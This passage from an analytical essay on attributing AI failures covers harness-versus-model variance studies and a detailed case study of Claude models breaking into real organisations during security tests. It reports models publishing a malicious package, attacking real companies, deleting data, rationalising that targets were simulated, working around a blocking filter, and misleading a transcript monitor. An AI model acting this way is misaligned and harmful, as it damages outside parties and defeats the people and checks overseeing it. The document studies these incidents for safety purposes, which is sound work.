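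In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) traced harmful replies back to training data. They mixed a small number of harmful examples into ordinary data, fine-tuned models on the mixture, and ranked the examples by how closely the model's internal response to each resembled its response to the harmful reply. For one model, 99.6% of the examples ranked in the top ten were ones they had planted. But a developer investigating a real failure may not have a distinct set of bad examples to find. OpenAI, for instance, suspected several training changes that had each looked beneficial.

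### How the range of cases shapes the answer

Researchers can compare how strongly the model and another condition, such as the prompt, affect results by running every model with every version of that condition. They then divide the variance, a measure of how widely the results spread around their average, into parts associated with the model, the other condition and particular pairings of the two, plus a part due to chance. This divides up the differences between results, so it doesn't raise quite the same problem as dividing one harm among its interacting causes.

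Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, tested medical agents by running five models in five harnesses, the software that controls what a model sees, which tools it can use and when it stops. Each combination attempted 107 tasks three times, for 8,025 runs. On average over four kinds of task, the model accounted for 58% of the variance, the harness for 12%, particular pairings of model and harness for 12%, and chance differences between reruns for 18%.

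*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which three models attempted 100 programming tasks in three harnesses. Changing the harness produced 7.8 times as much variance as changing the model. This is partly because the researchers picked models with similar scores on a public ranking, but built harnesses that ranged from a bare minimum to one with extensive checks and error recovery. Each model came first in one of the harnesses. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the ratio isn't universal and limit their argument to long tasks and models of comparable ability.

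Programming tasks don't always give that result. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) tested three other models in three harnesses on 642 tasks. The model accounted for 2.7% of the variance in success, the harness for 0.3% and the task itself for 32%. The model and harness shares are small partly because the paper analysed each task's result separately. Wang and colleagues averaged over tasks first, which removes the differences between tasks and much of the chance variation.

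Dropping a few models from a study can change whether the harness or the model produces more variance. On questions about long patient histories, Wang and colleagues found that the harness produced 0.64 times as much variance as the model across all five models, but 1.45 times as much across their three main models.

Averages can also hide opposite effects. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six leading models on safety benchmarks, both directly and inside three kinds of agent software. The kind that breaks a request into pieces lowered measured safety by 7.3 percentage points on average. But on the same flattery questions, it lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8, so whether this software causes unsafe answers depends on the model inside it.

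*The Harness Is the Model* (2026) measured how often four models, acting as banking agents, followed conduct rules in five harnesses. One model, qwen3.8-flash-next, ranked first of the four when a reviewer checked its work, following the rules in 93.6% of cases, but last when it had to search for the policy (82.1%). Another model's results did not differ significantly between harnesses. With 156 cases for each combination of model and harness, the evidence that harnesses affect the models differently is only suggestive.

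The user's request can matter more than the model. In *SHARP* (2026), a study of the social harms of language models, the request accounted for 25.8% of the variance in the risk of harm and the model for 13.9%. The other 60.3% includes both chance and any effects of particular pairings of model and request, which the analysis didn't separate.

The pharmacy table gives different shares for different ranges of cases, even though its numbers stay the same. The shares below are percentages of the variance between setups when the filter is off, rounded to whole numbers.

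| Setups included | Model version | Prompt | Particular pairings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both versions, with and without the chain's prompt, in equal numbers | 36% | 36% | 27% |
| Both versions in equal numbers, with the chain's prompt in 2% of setups | 17% | 47% | 36% |
| New version only, with and without the chain's prompt | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The first range suits an engineer who wants to know how the two conditions work together. The second is closer to what deployers do, and gives the prompt the largest share of the variance. But that share doesn't measure how much harm a repair would prevent, and across all deployers, returning to the previous version is still the better repair.

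The third range expresses Mackie's causal field in numbers, with the new version as part of the field. Reruns can show how much difference a condition made, if any, within the setups someone chose to test, so choosing those setups is part of choosing the cause.

A developer that tests its new version only with ordinary prompts and a working filter will correctly report 2 harmful replies per 1,000, while the pharmacy chain will correctly report 60 per 1,000 from its own setup. Rerunning the model more times won't show whether the developer should have tested a setup like the chain's. That depends on what the developer could have expected its customers to do, and one deployer in ten switches off the filter.

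## One set of incidents given two diagnoses: Claude's break-ins during security tests

In 2026 Anthropic diagnosed the same failures twice. Several Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during security tests. On July 30 the company attributed the break-ins mainly to faults in the test environment. On September 9 it judged that the models' own behaviour had been misaligned, meaning that it departed from what the developer wants. Between those dates its researchers reran the recorded sessions with small changes and began to hold the models to a stricter standard.

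### The four incidents

Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a player breaks into a practice network to find hidden text. Anthropic used environments built by a company called Irregular to measure how well its models could hack. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the prompt told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, and it set no limits on where they could look. A misunderstanding between the two companies had left the internet connection open, and neither knew. The models also ran without the filters that block hacking in Anthropic's public products, because Anthropic wanted to measure their own abilities.

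| Model | Runs | What it did | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a malicious package on PyPI, a public library of Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database | The session ran out of time |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records | The company's system stopped responding |
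| An unreleased research model | 1 | Broke into an unrelated organisation's system after its practice target had shut down | The model recognised a real company and stopped |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Broke into a third party's system after accidentally disabling its own target | The session reached its limit on text |

Anthropic found the first three incidents in July by searching about 141,000 recorded runs, after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. It found the fourth in August, then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Claude Opus 4.6 had tried to abort the task, but the command failed because of a fault in Anthropic's test software. The model tried seven more times before the session ended.

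### How the diagnosis moved

In July Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The prompt had given the models false information. The exercise instructed them to attack, and such exercises often contain realistic details, so a real-looking target wasn't proof of a real one. The models therefore believed, "arguably reasonably", that they were in a simulation. Anthropic was also reassured that the research model, its most recent, had stopped on its own. It added that the lengths Mythos 5 went to fell short of ideal behaviour.

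Reporters reading the same disclosure picked different causes. Horne (2026), in *Anthropic found Claude hacking real companies during supposedly sealed tests*, focused on the people who must make sure a test environment is sealed. The summary of Muncaster (2026), *Anthropic Reveals Claude Escaped Testing, Breaching Three Companies*, described the models as breaking "free of sandbox". This description is wrong because the models used a connection that somebody had left open.

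By August 31 the company had moved to a mixed diagnosis. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the break-ins to a failure of operational security and two faults in the models. The September assessment called those faults biased reasoning (interpreting the evidence in whatever way justifies continuing) and recklessness (pursuing a task even when this could do harm).

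### What the reruns showed

Anthropic's July account relied on the reasoning that the models write out before they act. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated. In September, Anthropic conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said it believed.

The researchers took each piece of evidence that Mythos 5 had seen during the session and showed it, alone, to a fresh copy of the same model. The fresh copies classified 79% of the pieces as signs of a real system, while Mythos 5 had clearly labelled only about 1% that way during the session. So the weights were capable of producing the correct classification, and something in the long session prevented it.

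Next, the researchers reran Mythos 5 from just before it committed to publishing the package, after editing the evidence to make it more obvious that the internet was real. The share of reruns in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went on to act outside the test stayed at roughly 45%. In one rerun, it wrote that it was looking at either the real package index or a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless".

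This weakens the July explanation, that a false prompt gave the model a false belief, which led it to attack. If the model attacked only because of that belief, changing the belief should have changed what it did. But when the researchers also added a line stating that the machine was live on the public internet, Mythos 5 never published the package by its original route, although in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. An accurate prompt might therefore have prevented the incident, as Anthropic had suggested in July.

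A reminder of the rules worked for a while. When a message restricting the model to the systems named in its task was the last thing it had read, Mythos 5 stopped at once in 90% of reruns, against none without the message. With three of the model's own turns in between, it stopped in 40%. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect. The missing statement of scope was thus a but-for condition for most of these reruns, but one sentence at the start of a session with nearly 1,900 actions might have faded long before the end. (It might also have kept the model from starting down that path, which a reminder in mid-session can't show.)

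The research model's decision to stop turned out to be mostly luck in sampling, though Anthropic had credited the model's weights in July. The researchers reran its session from the point where it recognised a real company, for up to ten actions each time, and it backed off in only 5.5% of reruns. It might have stopped later in the others. If each stretch of ten actions carried an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the chance of stopping within a hundred actions would be 43%. If a run that carries on once tends to carry on again, the chance would be much lower. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

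Some of the new evidence favoured the models. When the researchers added an instruction letting the research model end its task without penalty if the environment had failed, the model always gave up within four turns of losing its target. This result and the broken abort command in the Opus 4.6 session suggest that the lack of a working exit, which was part of the test setup, was an important condition.

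Opus 4.7 was different again, because it had known that its target was real. It acted against the company in about two thirds of reruns, whether or not the researchers added a record showing that the business was several years old. The figure fell to 23% when they added a notice forbidding access to the company's system, and to zero with a firm note from the operator. Opus 4.7 seems to have assumed that it had permission, and it questioned this in only 1.5% of reruns.

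### Swapping the weights

Anthropic tested how much the choice of model mattered by replaying the Mythos 5 session up to the same decision, then letting Mythos 5 and other models take the next turn. Mythos 5 held back in about 23% of reruns, the newer Mythos 5.1 in about 85%, and Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in all of them. The order changed in the research model's session, where Opus 5 almost never held back and the older Opus 4.6 did about 85% of the time.

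Anthropic also built a simulated replica in which the only solution to the exercise lay outside the permitted systems. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting malicious software or deceiving a person, in 82% of 150 runs. Opus 5 did so in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. The rates for the other five models ranged from 12% to 39%.

These rates are probably higher than in a real test, because a second AI system ran the scenario and was trying to provoke bad behaviour. A worse problem is that in every harmful run the model had written that some part of the situation was fake, and in the replica it was right. A model that can recognise simulated targets and attacks only those isn't dangerous in the way these figures suggest. The reason to worry is that the same conclusion was false in the real incidents. The gap between Mythos 5 and the other models is better evidence than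 any single rate, because all the models faced the same artificial conditions.

The models also responded differently when their actions were blocked. Anthropic's Claude Code has a filter that refuses dangerous actions and lets the agent try something else. When the researchers applied it to the recorded sessions and let the models continue, Mythos 5 often tried to work around the refusal, though only in simple ways. Opus 4.7 generally gave up attacking the real company. Of the three models, Mythos 5 came closest to acting like an agent determined to do harm, which would look for another way when blocked.

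### The search through training

Anthropic then looked for what had taught Mythos 5 to reason this way, but "could not identify a single root cause". In 60 test runs per model, scored for biased reasoning from 1 (best) to 10, Mythos 5 averaged about 4. Several older models averaged 5 or more, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 averaged under 2. Mild versions of the fault appeared in 2% to 4% of Mythos 5's training exercises and became less common as training went on, which suggests that training wasn't directly rewarding them.

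The researchers did find exercises in which Mythos 5 excused reckless or dishonest acts by reasoning that nothing was real. These made up about 0.025% of the total and were mostly tasks on mock websites where a flaw had made the intended solution impossible. In those exercises, the model was right that it was in a simulation. Since much of its training happens in simulations, it may have learned to assume it is in one whenever it is unsure.

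They also found that Anthropic had chosen between two versions of Mythos 5 before release. One was trained on deliberately impossible exercises that rewarded the model only for accepting failure. The other was trained without them, and its training also discouraged unnecessary questions. Employees found the second version much more usable, its alignment scores were only slightly worse, and weak evidence suggested that the impossible exercises made models lazy. Anthropic released the second version. Later it took a copy from midway through training and gave it a wider range of such exercises. That copy averaged 2.8 for biased reasoning, against 4.1 for the released model. Anthropic now calls leaving out the impossible exercises a mistake and thinks it probably contributed to the incidents.

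Anthropic reported no root cause despite this finding because it reserved the term for whatever produced the fault. Leaving out the exercises didn't produce the biased reasoning, which was stronger midway through training (5.2) than at the end. The exercises, like the pharmacy's missing filter, would have reduced the problem. An investigator who uses "root cause" to mean the place to aim a repair could have stopped the search here. However, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the omission, because the copy received more of these exercises than the abandoned version had.

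### New evidence and a new standard

A commentary by noze, *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*, argues that the September document contradicts the explanation Anthropic gave in July. The two accounts do contradict each other on what the models believed, but it is less clear that they do on the cause, and the answer differs from model to model.

The diagnosis for Mythos 5 changed mainly because of new evidence. In July Anthropic already knew that the model had written early on that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", and had then talked itself out of the worry. Anthropic didn't yet know that stronger signs that the environment was real would leave the model's behavior unchanged. For the research model, the change came almost entirely from evidence, since the reruns undid the earlier favorable finding.

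Opus 4.7 is the clearest case of a changed standard. In July, Anthropic reported that the model had recognised real systems and kept attacking them, but classified the incident as an operational failure. Later reruns made the model look somewhat better, because they showed it would respect a clear refusal of permission. Yet in September Anthropic called its conduct reckless, based on the facts it had already reported in July.

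In July, Anthropic wrote that whether an action is aligned depends on the model's understanding of its situation, so a false belief largely excused the models. In September, it also considered how the models had formed their beliefs. It called Mythos 5's assessment "negligent" because the model never systematically tested whether its surroundings were real, and because hunting for cryptocurrency was unlikely to be part of any exercise.

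I think Anthropic was applying an existing standard when it judged the model more strictly. Its system cards, the documents it publishes about each model, had already described biased reasoning and recklessness as faults in other Claude models. Anthropic was now willing to apply that standard to a model that had been given false information and ordered to attack.

### The five views applied to one case

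Anthropic said in September that the incidents would not have occurred if the environments had been isolated as intended, and also that Claude "should behave appropriately when other layers fail". Both can be true, because the first is about what would have prevented the incidents and the second is about how Claude should behave. The first needs a small qualification for Mythos 5. In a separate set of simulated tasks that it couldn't complete inside its sandbox, the model tried to cross the boundary in 59% of runs, so the isolation would have had to be able to withstand such attempts, as well as be switched on.

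Mill would accept all of this. The harm depended on the open connection, the weights, the disabled filters and probably the wording of the prompt. In July Anthropic agreed that many factors had contributed, and Mill would object only to its claim that the failure was closer to one kind than the other.

On Mackie's account, the two diagnoses compare different cases. Among security tests, the open connection distinguished these from the ones that went as planned. Among models that had an open connection, the difference between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 is the weights. In July, Anthropic compared Claude with OpenAI's agents, which had exploited an unknown flaw to get out. By comparison, Claude seemed to have simply used a connection that was already open.

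In a different test, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines advanced models, deliberately allowed internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. AISI ran the same challenge 122 times across several models and found such actions in 10 runs, so only one of the 79 runs with other models included them. A misconfiguration can't explain that difference. AISI's choices still mattered, and according to The Record it accepted that its "evaluation design choices and specific configurations" had enabled the incident to some degree. AISI published this on August 4, five days after Anthropic's first diagnosis.

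If the cause of a failure is whichever condition was abnormal, we have to choose a norm for judging abnormality. The open internet connection was abnormal by the norm of what both companies intended. The models broke no instruction in their prompts, which said "you have no internet access" but didn't forbid using it. Anthropic has since advised testers to write boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet". The weights were abnormal by the norm of proper function, which Anthropic's system cards supply. An outsider can't use frequency as the norm, because Anthropic reported that six of the 141,006 runs it searched in July ended in a break-in but didn't say how many of the others really had an open connection. We therefore can't tell whether the connection or the attack was rarer.

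Isolation would be the best thing to change first, because it is quick and protects outsiders whichever model is running. But it can't help with tests that need the internet, or with customers whose agents use it every day. Anthropic thinks these behaviours are unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to attack anything. It has still made several changes at once: it checks that environments are sealed and that exercises can be solved, stops runs that probe their boundaries, and trains on more exercises that reward giving up.

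The September diagnosis is better by the test of control because it names the weights, which only Anthropic could change. It still calls a configuration error in a third party's environment the "proximate cause", which is a strange use of the phrase. Mythos 5 reached the internet at about its thirtieth action and published its package some 1,400 actions later, so the error was far from the nearest cause in time. Anthropic was also responsible for the prompt, the disabled filters and the lack of live monitoring.

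We can try using the replica's figures to divide the harm between the open connection and the Mythos 5 weights. We assume that a sealed test harms no outsider, whichever model is in it, and that an open test has the same results as the replica. Mythos 5 then does severe harm in 82% of open-test runs. Averaging over the two orders in which the connection and the weights could be introduced gives these shares.

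| Model that Mythos 5 replaces | Its rate in an open test | Share of the open connection | Share of the Mythos 5 weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 70% | 30% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 57% | 43% |
| A model that never does severe harm | 0% | 50% | 50% |

The open connection is assigned at least half of the harm in every row, because the harm would not have happened without it. The weights' share depends on which model we treat as the baseline. The last row uses the September norm, that Claude should behave well even when the connection is open. The weights' share rises from 30% in the first row to 50% in the last, although the evidence about Mythos 5 is the same.

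### What outsiders have checked

Both diagnoses came from the company that trained the models. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, agreed to investigate all four incidents, with access to staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. The agreement was initially for eight weeks and could be extended. METR appears to have published no findings by early December 2026. Irregular told Axios that it was conducting its own investigation (*Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, 2026).

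METR reviewed a related claim, Anthropic's statement that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, thought this was probably true, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it removed nothing.

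The September tests give some support to their caution about safeguards. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reviews transcripts after the fact, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to classify everything as not real. When the researchers hid that reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%.

AISI and Anthropic also disagree about why newer models behave better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) gives two possible explanations, improved training and a better sense of when somebody is testing the model. If the second is right, new weights may have improved the test results without fixing the fault. AISI researchers also told Axios, for *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), that they weren't sure when the Mythos 5 agent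 understood that its actions were real. Anthropic has published the full Mythos 5 session from its own incident, so other researchers can look for that moment themselves.
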